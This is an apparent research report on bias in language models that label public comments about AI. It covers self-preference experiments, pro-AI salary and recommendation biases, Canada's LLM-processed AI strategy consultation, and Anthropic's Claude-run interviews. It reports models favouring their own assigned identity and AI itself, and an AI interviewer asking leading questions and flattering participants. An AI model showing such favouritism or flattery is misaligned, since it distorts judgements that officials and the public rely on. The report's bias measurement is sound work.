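*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports a much larger effect. It covers 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries. The main test was a word-association task adapted from psychology, in which a model received a list of good words, such as "peace", and bad words, such as "war", and wrote one of two names next to each. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched good words to their own names and bad words to a rival's in 87% to 98% of answers.

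When the researchers reached GPT-4o through its programming interface (API), the preference disappeared. They suspected that the website's hidden instructions identify the model as ChatGPT, while the API version often lacks this information. They therefore added a line stating, truthfully or falsely, which model it was.

| Identity given to GPT-4o through the API | Answers favouring GPT over Gemini | Answers favouring OpenAI over Google |
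|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | – |
| ChatGPT | 94% | 98% |
| A rival model | 0.2% | 10% |

The preference depended on the identity given in the instructions, even when that identity was false. It also appeared when the researchers told models they were "Kingo", a chatbot that doesn't exist. Results for the companies' chief executives were more mixed. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o still favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman, though by less than when told it was Gemini.

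Word associations may have little effect on practical judgements, so the researchers also asked for ratings of job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. The descriptions differed only in which AI model the candidate had praised or the product used. In 20 of 24 tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. For example, when GPT-4o was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it rated the medical chatbot's safety at 4.77 out of 7 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When it was assigned the identity of Gemini, it rated the GPT version at 4.57 and the Gemini version at 5.12. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference.

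These results suggest that a ministry could get different readings from the same model depending on how the ministry accesses it. An analysis tool built on an API may not give the model an identity, while a branded assistant probably does. However, the models in these experiments are more than a year old, and newer ones may identify themselves correctly without instruction. Product ratings are also easier to influence than complaint labels, because a question such as how safe a chatbot seems on a scale of 1 to 7 has no correct answer.

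Favouritism towards a maker's country is less clear, and results for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, differ between tasks. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and Chen, 2025) measured how four leading models rated world leaders and found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, DeepSeek agreed less with statements when told that the author was Chinese.

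### AI as a subject

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models favour AI itself. The January 2026 version reports three experiments, each with up to 17 models.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked models to list the five best fields to study, sectors for a new business, industries to work in or investments. None of the 100 differently worded questions mentioned AI. The four commercial models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, put AI on 88% of their lists and usually ranked it first. The 13 open models put it on 75% of theirs. AI appeared on all of the commercial models' lists of business sectors, but on only 70% of their lists of investments.

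The experiment doesn't show that the advice was wrong, because it had no independent ranking to compare the lists with, and AI may well have been a good field to study or invest in. The questions also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options "right now", and the researchers cite other work that found this wording makes models recommend AI more often.

The salary experiment did have correct answers. The researchers used records that US employers file when they want to hire foreign workers, and matched AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, place and industry. Models then estimated the pay for each job, and the researchers calculated the percentage error:

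error = (estimated salary − actual salary) / actual salary × 100

For instance, an estimate of $132,000 for a job that pays $120,000 has an error of +10%. The researchers subtracted the average error for other jobs from the average error for AI jobs, so a model that overestimated every salary by the same percentage would score zero. The commercial models overestimated AI salaries by 10.3 percentage points more than other salaries, and the open models by 4.2 points more. Claude had the largest gap, at 13.0 points. One open model showed no clear gap, and none had a significant gap in the opposite direction.

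In the third experiment, the researchers examined how 12 open models represent text internally as numbers. They measured how similar the representation of "Artificial Intelligence" was to those of phrases such as "The leading academic discipline", and did the same for 13 other fields. AI was the closest field on average, but it was also the closest to neutral phrases and to negative ones such as "The most disappointing academic discipline". Earth Science, which is not known for attracting hype, usually came second. These results are poor evidence that the models favour AI. They suggest that AI is close to many phrases about academic fields, whether flattering or not.

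A revised version of the paper leaves out this experiment and tests 11 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. AI appeared on about three quarters of the recommendation lists. The gap in salary errors was 7.5 points, and all 11 models had a gap in AI's favour.

The revision also adds a more controlled test, in which the researchers changed only the job title. Replacing an ordinary title with an AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%. Some increase was reasonable, because the AI jobs in the records paid more than the matched jobs. But the estimates rose 7.3% more than this premium justified, which implies a real premium of less than 3%. The researchers had too few jobs whose titles differed only in the word "AI", so they swapped whole titles, and other words in those titles may have contributed to the effect.

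In another new experiment, the models estimated how many students had completed US degree programmes. They overestimated the figures for AI programmes by 28% more than those for similar computing programmes. Part of this gap may be because the figures for new programmes are hard to estimate. When the researchers used only programmes that also had figures for the previous year, the gap fell to 15% and was only just statistically significant.

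### From recommending AI to labelling complaints about it

None of these experiments tested whether a model can correctly label the writer's view in a comment about AI, which is what a ministry needs. A model has to supply an opinion when it recommends a field of study, but a comment such as "AI has ruined my trade" already contains the opinion to be labelled. A model that always recommends AI as a field of study could therefore still label that comment as a complaint.

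The job-title experiment is the best reason to think that pro-AI bias could carry over to opinion labels. The models' salary estimates changed with the job title even when the other details were the same. But those details didn't include the salary, so the models had to guess it, whereas a clear complaint leaves much less to guess. If pro-AI bias does affect opinion labels, it will probably do so most for comments that are sarcastic, conditional or vague, which are already hard for models to classify.

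The direction of any effect is also uncertain. The same model could overestimate both the pay for AI jobs and the number of people worried about AI. In the 150 Reddit posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues checked, an OpenAI model's errors didn't clearly favour either side.

Self-preference is even less relevant to labelling, unless respondents wrote their comments with the same model that labels them. It could matter more when one model checks another's work. For example, if an agency uses one GPT model to summarise comments and another to judge whether the summary is fair, the second may be too generous. Telling the second model where the summary came from could add to the problem. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, models rated a selection about 0.4 points higher out of 7 when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it said that another language model had made it, whether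 or not the label was true.

### Swapping the company or the technology

A counterfactual test could measure bias in opinion labels by changing only one feature of a text and comparing the labels for the two versions. To test whether models favour their makers, researchers would collect real comments about AI companies and make copies that differ only in the company named. For example, "OpenAI used my novel without asking" would become "Google used my novel without asking". People would label both versions without being told about the swap, and so would models from several companies.

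The researchers should compare different models on the same company, as Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers. Suppose OpenAI's model misses 14% of the complaints that name OpenAI and 10% of the same complaints when they name Google. The gap could be due to favouritism, but if models from Google and Anthropic show the same gap, complaints that name OpenAI must be harder to classify for some other reason. A made-up company would be a useful baseline, since it has no connection to any model's developer and doesn't appear in any model's training data.

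To test for pro-AI bias, they would replace AI with another technology. "AI is being rushed into schools" could become "Virtual reality is being rushed into schools". The test needs both critical and favourable comments, because a model may simply be worse at reading comments about AI. These invented results show the difference:

| Comments the model labels wrongly | About AI | About virtual reality |
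|---|---|---|
| Critical comments | 13% | 10% |
| Favourable comments | 8% | 8% |

The model makes more mistakes on comments about AI only when they are critical, which is consistent with pro-AI bias if it labels those comments as neutral or favourable. If it also got 11% of the favourable comments about AI wrong, the more likely explanation would be that comments about AI are harder to classify. A bias of this size would have a modest effect on the overall share of critical comments. If 60% of comments were critical, missing an extra 3% of them would lower the reported share by 1.8 percentage points.

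If the swap changed whether the model labelled a critical comment correctly in 7% of cases, researchers would need about 600 critical comments for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy between the two versions. They would have to discard comments that make no sense after the swap, such as a complaint that a chatbot invented a court case. People would also need to label both versions, because a new company or technology can change what a comment means. Without those human labels, researchers could see that the model's label had changed but not which of its labels was wrong.

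An average could still hide large biases that cancel out. When Popov put Claude's name in the filenames of four human-written texts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one text 0.75 points higher than when the filename had a rival's name, and another 0.56 points lower. Researchers should report results for different kinds of comment as well as the average. They should also run the test with and without an instruction that tells the model who it is, given what Lehr and colleagues found.

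Two of the experiments above come close to this design. Trabelsi and colleagues swapped job titles and compared the estimates with real salaries, but they didn't study opinions. Lehr and colleagues swapped the model behind a product, but there were no correct answers to check the ratings against. Rahimzadeh and colleagues have suitable material, human-labelled posts about ChatGPT and its rivals, but 150 posts are too few to detect a difference of a few points between companies.

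## Canada's AI strategy consultation, read by four language models

Governments already use language models to read complaints about AI. The best-documented case is in Canada, where ISED spent 30 days in October 2025 asking the public what should go into the country's next AI strategy. More than 11,300 people sent in over 64,600 answers, and ISED sorted them with models from four AI companies. It then published both the answers and its summary, so outsiders can compare them.

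### The questions and the people who answered them

ISED asked 26 open questions under eight headings it called pillars. Seven of the questions were about commercialising AI and building up Canadian AI companies, and three were about safety and public trust. Most were based on the assumption that Canada should have more AI. One was "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" ISED did not ask whether people wanted AI to be used more widely, so anyone who didn't had to say so in reply to a question about something else.

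On average, people answered about six of the 26 questions. Someone who answered every question counts 26 times in a tally of answers, while an illustrator who cared only about copyright might count once. The share of answers that express a view can therefore differ a lot from the share of people who hold it.

Not much is known about who took part. About 83% answered as individuals and the rest for organisations. Only 1,860 people named the sector they worked in, and 35% of those chose IT. ISED repeats the 35% on its web page beside the figure of more than 11,000 participants, but doesn't mention that five in six participants did not answer the question. Of the 3,146 people who gave their age group, 156 were 65 or older. Of the 3,132 who said where their organisation was, 7.6% named Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population.

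### What ISED disclosed about its pipeline

ISED analysed the answers with SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool that analyses keywords, topics and sentiment. ISED also built its own classification pipeline with Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and ISED classified the answers by question, pillar and sentiment. Staff reviewed the results at several stages. Outside research experts advised on the method and suggested a way to improve the search for minority opinions.

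In December 2025, while this work was under way, AI minister Evan Solomon said the government's AI platform was translating and summarising comments (Karadeglija, 2025, *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*). ISED's later description of the pipeline doesn't mention translation, so readers can't tell whether the models classified French answers in French or in English.

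The models also wrote part of the report. ISED states that it paraphrased some of their output and copied some directly. The paragraph disclosing this appears twice in a row in almost the same words, which suggests a hasty final edit.

| Subject | What ISED published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The names of all four | Which model did which task, and what happened when they disagreed |
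| Instructions | The purpose of the pipeline | The prompts |
| Accuracy | "At least a 90% success rate" | What counted as success, and how many answers people checked |
| Human review | That it took place at several stages | Whether reviewers saw the models' labels first |
| Results | Themes, described in words | How many people held each view |
| Text written by models | That the report contains some | Which passages |

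The 90% is the share of answers that the pipeline successfully sorted into "specific intents", a term ISED doesn't define. Reviewers may have labelled a sample of answers without seeing the models' labels, and found that the two matched nine times out of ten. Or they may have checked the models' labels and rejected fewer than one in ten, which is probably an easier test to pass, as the UK Department for Transport's trials suggested. Even if reviewers used the first method, about 6,500 answers could be in the wrong category, enough to distort how common a view appears. The figure also covers only the sorting, and ISED gives no measure of whether the sentences in its summary match what people wrote.

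ISED credits its method with "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time", but it reports no test for bias. Using models from competing companies could have reduced bias, but only if all four models labelled the same answers and didn't share the same bias. For example, if OpenAI's model tended to miss complaints about OpenAI, the other three could have outvoted it. If one model cleaned the answers and another sorted them, nothing would have corrected either model's bias.

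On 5 February 2026, Solomon told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that AI had done in eight days what would otherwise have taken at least eight months (*Evidence*, 2026). ISED had published the results only that week, three months after the consultation closed, so the eight days can't cover the whole process. Solomon added that the AI summaries "were not determinative". He said he and his team had themselves read the reports from the government's expert advisers, but he didn't claim that anyone had read all 11,300 public submissions.

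### The experts' missing disagreements

Those advisers were the 28 members of the AI Strategy Task Force, whom Solomon had chosen from business, universities and other organisations. They wrote 32 reports, which ISED analysed the same way as the public's answers.

The law professor Michael Geist checked this part of the summary by uploading all 32 reports to the AI services ChatGPT and Perplexity and asking for the main themes and areas of disagreement. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, he argues that the government consistently softened what the experts had written. Some experts thought that grants protected companies from competition without winning them customers, and that the government should buy the companies' products instead. Some wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. Geist found little sign of these disputes in the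 official summary.

His method has its own weaknesses. A model asked for disagreements will probably produce some, and Najera and colleagues found that changing only the prompt could give very different lists of themes. But people who read the reports reached similar conclusions. BetaKit (2026), a Canadian technology news site whose staff read all of them, described a "fractured but urgent road map". BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* quotes Jaxson Khan, a former ISED adviser who read some of the reports, as writing that the experts' diagnosis was often consistent "but the prescriptions are not".

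The official summary also supports Geist. Its three pages on the task force reports mention "broad consensus" and "widespread support" but describe no disagreements between members. However, Geist overstates his case when he writes that the summary leaves out the experts' criticism of slow government procurement. It mentions "risk-averse purchasing behaviours" and the need to streamline procurement.

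This is evidence that the summary hid conflict, but not that it favoured AI. The views that Geist found softened include impatience with the government's slow pace and warnings against broad regulation. Many AI companies share these views, so a summary with a pro-AI bias would be more likely to keep them. Officials could also have softened the views themselves. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that people spin results all the time without AI.

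We also can't judge from his comparison how well the pipeline handled the public's answers, because he didn't analyse them. Geist wrote that the government had not posted them, but the catalogue entry for the dataset (ISED, 2026) lists a publication date of 2 February, the same week as the report.

### How the public's views changed in the conclusion

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, examined how calls for regulation changed within the official summary. In the chapter on the public's answers, respondents want "meaningful regulation" and, for generative AI, "strict regulation" with penalties. In the conclusion, Scassa found only "regulatory clarity", streamlined rules and a "general consensus" that trust depends on good governance, supported by standards, audits and AI literacy programmes. She considers these mostly self-regulation unless a law backs them, and calls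 the consensus "rather convenient" for a government that was probably heading that way already. The conclusion also mentions strict liability laws, but it is still clearly milder than the chapter it draws on.

The chapter also reports that many respondents "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and that many warned of an AI bubble, but neither point appears in the conclusion or among the key themes on ISED's web page. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) still reported that the consultation showed "a deep skepticism of the technology". The pipeline had therefore detected the scepticism, but a person or a model left it out when condensing the findings.

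In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, objects that the summary recommends both strong regulation and faster growth with fewer obstacles, without showing how often people asked for each. Attard-Frost calls the result a "false consensus". Part of the conflict is between the public, which demanded strict regulation, and the expert task force, which called for "streamlining regulatory frameworks" to build infrastructure faster, a phrase Attard-Frost quotes. ISED describes the two groups in separate chapters but combines their views in the conclusion. It acknowledges that people were "divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks", but gives no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the split was 50 to 50 or 90 to 10.

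Attard-Frost also raises questions about privacy. People couldn't opt out of having language models process their answers, and ISED didn't say whether any personal data left the country, although three of the four models came from American companies. Solomon told the committee that the AI ran "on a government system", which is only a partial answer. ISED removed names from the published dataset, but the job descriptions and personal stories still in it could identify people. For its next AI consultation, which opened in July 2026, ISED warned people in *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), before they responded, that it might use AI tools on their answers and post the answers online.

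Publishing the answers has this drawback, but it also lets outsiders check the government's work. Scassa credits ISED's openness with making the criticism possible without a long access-to-information request, and thinks all government consultations should be this open. She suspects that other departments have used AI on public submissions without disclosing it. She also warns that describing a technical method can make results seem more objective than they are.

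### BetaKit's keyword count

BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* (April 2026) appears to be the only published reanalysis of the public's answers. Its reporters chose four themes from the official summary and used a text analysis tool to find common words in the answers. They drew up a list of keywords for each theme from those words and counted them with a short program. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries, words about harms in 34.6%, words about environmental harms in 27%, and words about productivity in 21%. BetaKit concluded that Canadians are as concerned about AI's harms as they are excited about its economic benefits.

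The count doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures which words people used, not what they thought. "Privacy" was one of the keywords for harm, so the sentence "Our privacy laws are strict enough already" would count as concern about AI. A response saying that AI would bring no economic growth could count as mentioning its benefits.

Respondents probably took some of their words from the questions. The ten most common word families in the answers were ethics, sector, industry, investment, risk, environment, talent, funding, training and education. The first seven appear in the 26 questions. ISED used "environment" when it asked about the "business enabling environment". If BetaKit's word list for environmental harms included "environment", a request for a better business environment would count as concern about environmental harm.

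A different list of keywords could easily reverse a gap of one percentage point. BetaKit also doesn't make clear whether an "entry" is one answer or everything one person submitted. If it is one answer, people who answered many questions count many times.

The official summary lists AI adoption as its second theme because it follows the order of the questionnaire, where adoption was the second pillar. BetaKit takes that position as a sign of importance, and so also suggests that productivity may matter less to the public than the summary implies.

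The result for environmental harms is better evidence of real concern than the use of a word such as "investment", which the questions had already introduced. None of the questions mentioned energy, water or climate, so people who wrote about them raised the subject themselves. Even if a third of the matches were really about the business environment, the subject would still have come up in 18% of entries.

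BetaKit asked Solomon's office how the government had weighted the answers. A spokesperson referred BetaKit to the summary and the dataset but didn't comment on the weighting. Having people label a random sample of the answers without seeing any model's labels would be a more reliable check, but nobody appears to have done this.

### Those who stayed away

Some critics of the consultation refused to take part. In an open letter, they objected to the short deadline, the "leading language" of the questions and the lack of human rights experts on the task force. They then set up their own People's Consultation on AI, which opened in January 2026. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada's 30-day rapid sprint* (2026) reports that they wanted to break away from "industry-dominated frames".

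They received 65 submissions and sent them to the government on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Several were about job losses. A lawyers' association asked for mandatory human rights assessments of government AI systems, and a parents' group complained that public debate treats AI as inevitable. A participant who looked through some of the submissions found that many raised similar concerns about regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright, according to a mailing list post by Marita (2026). The official summary covers all of these subjects, so the boycott doesn't seem to have kept any major topic out of it.

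The boycott could have changed how common each view appeared, but only slightly. In an email that Marita forwarded, the organisers said there were 275 signatories. Even if all of them had taken part and agreed on everything, each view's share of participants would have changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. But some signatories were organisations that speak for many people, and a headcount doesn't measure how good their arguments were.

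Some submissions may not have come from real people. At the committee hearing, the opposition MP Luc Thériault pointed out that the survey accepted anonymous answers, so anyone could have flooded it with machine-written ones. In reply, Solomon defended the consultation's openness and speed but didn't address the point.

### Cohere's other connections

Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, served in the task force's group on safety and public trust. Cohere's model therefore helped summarise the work of a task force that included a Cohere executive. The government also had a financial interest in the company. It had put $240 million into a Cohere data centre project and signed an agreement to use its technology, according to an exchange in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

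Nothing published so far shows that these connections affected the results. The summary of the task force reports names no AI companies, so any favouritism towards Cohere would have to be indirect. The summary recommends helping "homegrown champions" to grow, which would benefit Cohere as well as other members' companies. But the government had asked the task force how to do that. ISED could test for an effect by running the analysis again without Cohere's model.

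### An earlier consultation summarised with Copilot

The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees Canada's federal public service, used a language model on public comments about AI before ISED did. In September and October 2024, it asked the public how the service should use AI. It received 283 online submissions and used Microsoft Copilot to help combine them and draft the report, according to the Government of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*.

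A few people could have read 283 submissions in about a week, so the argument that officials need AI to handle huge volumes of text is much weaker here. The officials who checked the report's facts were also developing the strategy, so they knew the subject well but weren't independent.

Before using Copilot, the Secretariat's staff removed the names of people and companies, a precaution that ISED doesn't report taking. This protects privacy, and it would also reduce the kind of bias that Germani and Spitale found when they told models who had written a text. The disadvantage is that a complaint about a particular company no longer names the company.

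The report gives no accuracy figure and doesn't count how many people held each view. In places, it is hard to tell whether an opinion is the public's or the government's. For example, the section on feedback includes the claim that AI "should streamline service delivery" without attributing it to anyone. The report also lists analysing "feedback from public consultations" among the common suggestions for using AI. People may well have suggested this, but Copilot helped write the report, so it would be useful to know how many did.

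A year later, ISED explained its methods in more detail. It named four models, described the stages of the work and gave a success rate, though a vague one.

### What the 2026 strategy took from the summary

The prime minister, Mark Carney, launched the new strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). In his foreword to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon cites the 11,000 submissions and writes that the strategy "reflects their voices".

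It is hard to tell how far this is true. The strategy promises Canadian-controlled computing infrastructure and free AI literacy training, and the summary reported support for both. But ISED had asked how to provide them, so they would have come up in the answers whether or not they were public priorities.

The strategy and the summary differ in emphasis on adoption. Respondents had urged a "cautious, evidence-based approach", while the government wants to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The strategy's overview of public opinion reports that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society and 36% think it is harmful, without attributing these figures to the consultation. They could not have come from ISED's summary, which contains no counts of opinions.

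Protecting the public did become more prominent. In February, Solomon listed "protect" as the last of three pillars, and in June it was the first of six. The consultation may have contributed to this, but so may the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. BetaKit reports that Solomon pressed OpenAI for stronger safety measures after it emerged that the company had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account.

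Concerns that people raised without being asked are a better test of the consultation's influence. The environment is one such concern. The strategy addresses it by linking new data centres to clean energy and environmental standards, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study in which simulated Canadians rated the government's plans.

None of the 26 questions was about the use of creative work to train AI, but the summary reported demands for consent, fair payment and stronger intellectual property laws. The word "copyright" doesn't appear in the 50-page strategy, according to Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* (2026). In this case, the models and their reviewers had passed on the complaint, and the government left it out of the strategy.

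## Anthropic's interviews and its survey of the public

In December 2025, Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, interview 80,508 Claude users about AI and then sort their answers. Anthropic both wrote the questions and supplied the model, whereas in Canada the government wrote the questions and AI companies supplied the models. Also around December 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 51,993 Americans fixed questions on Anthropic's behalf.

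In Anthropic's interviews, 22.3% of participants raised jobs or the economy as a concern, while in its survey, 64% of Americans were worried about job loss. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic asked different people different questions in the two studies and counted the answers differently.

### The interviews

For one week, Anthropic invited Claude.ai users to a 10- to 15-minute conversation with a version of Claude instructed to act as an interviewer. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone about the same set of subjects. Classifiers built on Claude then identified each person's main hope and every concern they had raised, and scored their overall attitude to AI from 1 to 7.

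The most common hope was to do better work by leaving routine tasks to AI (18.8%). The most common concern was that AI is unreliable (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Only 6.7% raised existential risk, which includes AI escaping human control or causing extinction. About 11% had no concerns.

Two thirds of participants scored 5 or higher for overall attitude, which Anthropic reports as "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively". All the participants were Claude users who had agreed to an interview. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University found that in early 2025, only 9% of Americans who used language models had ever used Claude, compared with 72% for ChatGPT. Anthropic acknowledges that its participants had already found AI useful enough to keep using it. The Next Web's title, *The largest AI survey ever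 reveals what humans actually want*, omits this caveat.

Other choices made AI look less popular. Almost half the participants came from North America and Western Europe, where attitudes were among the least favourable, so weighting the results by world population would probably raise the 67% slightly. Anthropic also counts the remaining third as negative in its regional chart, although that third must include people who scored 4, the middle of the scale.

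Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. Thorpe's *We need to build a qualitative renaissance* reports that the claim caused controversy among market researchers. Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (2026) explains that "qualitative" refers to a study's purpose as well as the kind of data it collects. Such studies usually try to understand people's experiences, not to estimate how many people share a view. By that standard, the list of hopes and fears from the interviews is more valuable than the percentages.

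### The survey

Anthropic (2026) calls its survey series the Anthropic Public Record. YouGov collected the first set of answers from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Participants were at least 16 years old, and the published figures are weighted to match the US population on state, age, gender, education and ethnicity. The national figures have a margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points, which accounts for chance but not for any difference between people who join online panels and people who don't.

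Unlike the interviews, the survey included people who never use AI. Participants saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. It says 64% of Americans fear job loss, but that figure includes people who were only "somewhat worried" about it.

Participants could choose only three hopes from a list of 17, and curing diseases came first, at 48%. This limit made hopes harder to register than fears, so the results don't establish that more Americans fear job loss than hope for cures. Anthropic warns readers not to compare the two sets of figures.

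Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The survey also found that 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Of eight specific areas, however, only privacy and child safety had a majority in favor of more than a minimal government role. The 71% therefore probably includes many people who want the government to do little in most areas.

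### The gap between the two job figures

Part of the 42-point gap arises because the interviews covered only AI users, and covered the whole world. The published figures allow a rough adjustment for both:

| Group | Worried about job loss (survey) or raised jobs and the economy (interviews) |
|---|---|
| Survey, all Americans | 64% |
| Survey, people who use AI at work every day | 54% |
| Interviews, North Americans | 24.6% |
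| Interviews, everyone | 22.3% |

Comparing the two middle rows reduces the gap to about 29 points. The adjustment is imperfect because the interviewees had chosen Claude and volunteered to talk about it, so they may have been less worried than other daily users, who may use AI for work without liking it.

The categories don't match either, but this probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because "jobs and economy" in the interviews also covers inequality and stagnant wages. Anthropic found that 18% of interviewees discussed economic displacement anywhere in their interview.

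Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the interviews used open questions and the survey used prompted ones. Interviewees had to think of their own concerns, and raised 2.3 on average, while survey participants only had to recognise concerns on a list of 20 harms. Three of the harms worried 64%, 56% and 52% of participants, and each of the other 17 worried between a quarter and a half, so the average participant was worried about between six and ten harms.

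Other concerns show a similar gap:

| Concern in the survey | Survey | Closest concern in the interviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 64% | Jobs and economy | 22.3% |
| Dependency that leaves people unable to think for themselves | 56% | Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% |
| Misinformation | 52% | Misinformation | 13.6% |

All three concerns were about three to four times as common in the survey as in the interviews, and the ratio was smallest for jobs. This is evidence against Claude having overlooked job worries in particular, though it may still have missed concerns of every kind.

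The wording of the question may also have lowered the job figure. After people had described their vision, the interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", rather than what worried them about AI. Someone who hoped AI would help them write a novel might answer with a worry about machine-made novels and never mention layoffs, even if they thought about layoffs often.

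An earlier test of the same tool supports this explanation. Anthropic (2025) recruited 1,250 professionals through websites that pay people for small tasks, and had Claude interview them about work, including how they felt about AI's role in their future. Of the 1,000 people in the general sample, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's impact on their future. That is close to the 54% of daily users in the survey who worried about job loss, and more than twice the North American figure from the later interviews. The samples and categories differ, so the match may be partly coincidence. But many people evidently do express anxiety to an AI interviewer when it asks about the right subject.

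Coding errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap. A classifier with no false positives would have to miss more than half of the people who voiced the worry to report 24.6% when the true figure was 54%. Smaller errors could still contribute, but the published figures can't separate their effect from that of the questions or of who volunteered. Anthropic could separate these effects by giving the survey's list of harms to a random group of Claude users, asking a random group from YouGov's panel the open question, and having people code some of the answers.

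### Does using AI reduce worry about jobs?

The survey found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that using AI may help people gain skills or notice its limits. Fear of job loss could also lead people to avoid AI. Anthropic thinks the general optimism of its heaviest users probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

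In the interviews reported in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), people whose occupations involve many tasks that Claude already performs were more likely to say that AI threatened their own job. Those in the quarter with the most such tasks raised this worry three times as often as those in the quarter with the fewest. People who reported the largest gains in speed were also more worried than those who reported modest gains.

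The two findings are compatible because the survey compares users with non-users, while the interviews compare users with one another. A programmer may use AI every day because the job demands it, and worry for the same reason. But a company that quoted only the 54% and the 70% could suggest that using its product reduces people's fears.

About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. They worried less than the general public about every harm on the list and trusted AI companies more, but they were no less likely to want the government involved (74%, compared with 71% of the public overall).

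### Hopes before concerns

The interviewer asked about hopes first. Anthropic lists this as a limitation and says it may have led people to dwell on the positive and to put less effort into their later answers.

In *what the ai*, an interview transcript that one participant posted online, Claude asked what the participant had last used a chatbot for, what they would choose if AI could help with anything, and what larger hope lay behind that choice. It then asked about a time when AI had been a step towards that hope, and what made AI "particularly good" for the purpose. It asked about concerns only after that, and returned to how AI had helped after two questions.

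*SparkMe* (2026), a study of AI interviewers, defines a question as leading if it adds new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the answer. The question about what made AI "particularly good" contains a presupposition, although the participant had just described AI helping. Claude also paraphrased and praised most answers. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), another study of AI interviewers, classes praise separately, as a way of building rapport. Claude praised criticism too, calling one of the participant's objections to AI-generated art a "really thoughtful distinction". Claude also asked what would happen if AI development continued in a "replacement-focused direction", which leads the participant towards a gloomy answer.

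One transcript isn't enough to show how Claude behaved in all 80,508 interviews, but the questions followed the order Anthropic had planned. The participant didn't mention that chatbots flatter their users, and that this might lead some people to psychosis, until Claude asked at the end whether there was anything to add. Anthropic says it drew its list of concerns from answers to the concerns question, so it may not have counted a worry raised this late.

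One of Anthropic's main findings is that people who mention a benefit of AI are more likely to mention the matching harm. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic argues that the structure of the interview can't explain this pattern, because the pattern would then be about equally strong for every pair of benefits and harms, and it varies from 1.6 to 3 times the expected rate.

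This is a reasonable argument, but talkativeness could also explain the pattern. Talkative people mention more of everything, so benefits and harms would tend to appear together in long interviews even if the two were unrelated. The argument also concerns only how often hopes and fears appear together, not whether the 67% is accurate. That figure could still be too high because people had spent half the interview describing what they liked.

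### Interviews and names that Anthropic removed

Claude interviewed 112,846 people, but Anthropic discarded about 32,000 of the interviews as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal", according to the report's appendix as quoted by benn in *Compacting*. Removing junk responses is normal, but people who dislike AI may be more likely to give an AI interviewer rude or one-word answers.

Anthropic removed 29% of the interviews, which could have changed the result substantially. Including them would lower the share of people with a positive attitude from 67% to 48% if everyone removed was negative or neutral, and raise it to 76% if everyone was positive. Neither extreme is plausible, and many of the removed interviews probably contained no opinion. A count of the hostile ones would show how much removing them affected the result.

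Anthropic also filtered out people who didn't answer the question about concerns, which would tend to make concern look more common. According to Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, the appendix reports that 97.6% of people gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns. If the 22.3% who raised jobs and the economy are a share of that 88.1%, they make up 19.6% of all participants.

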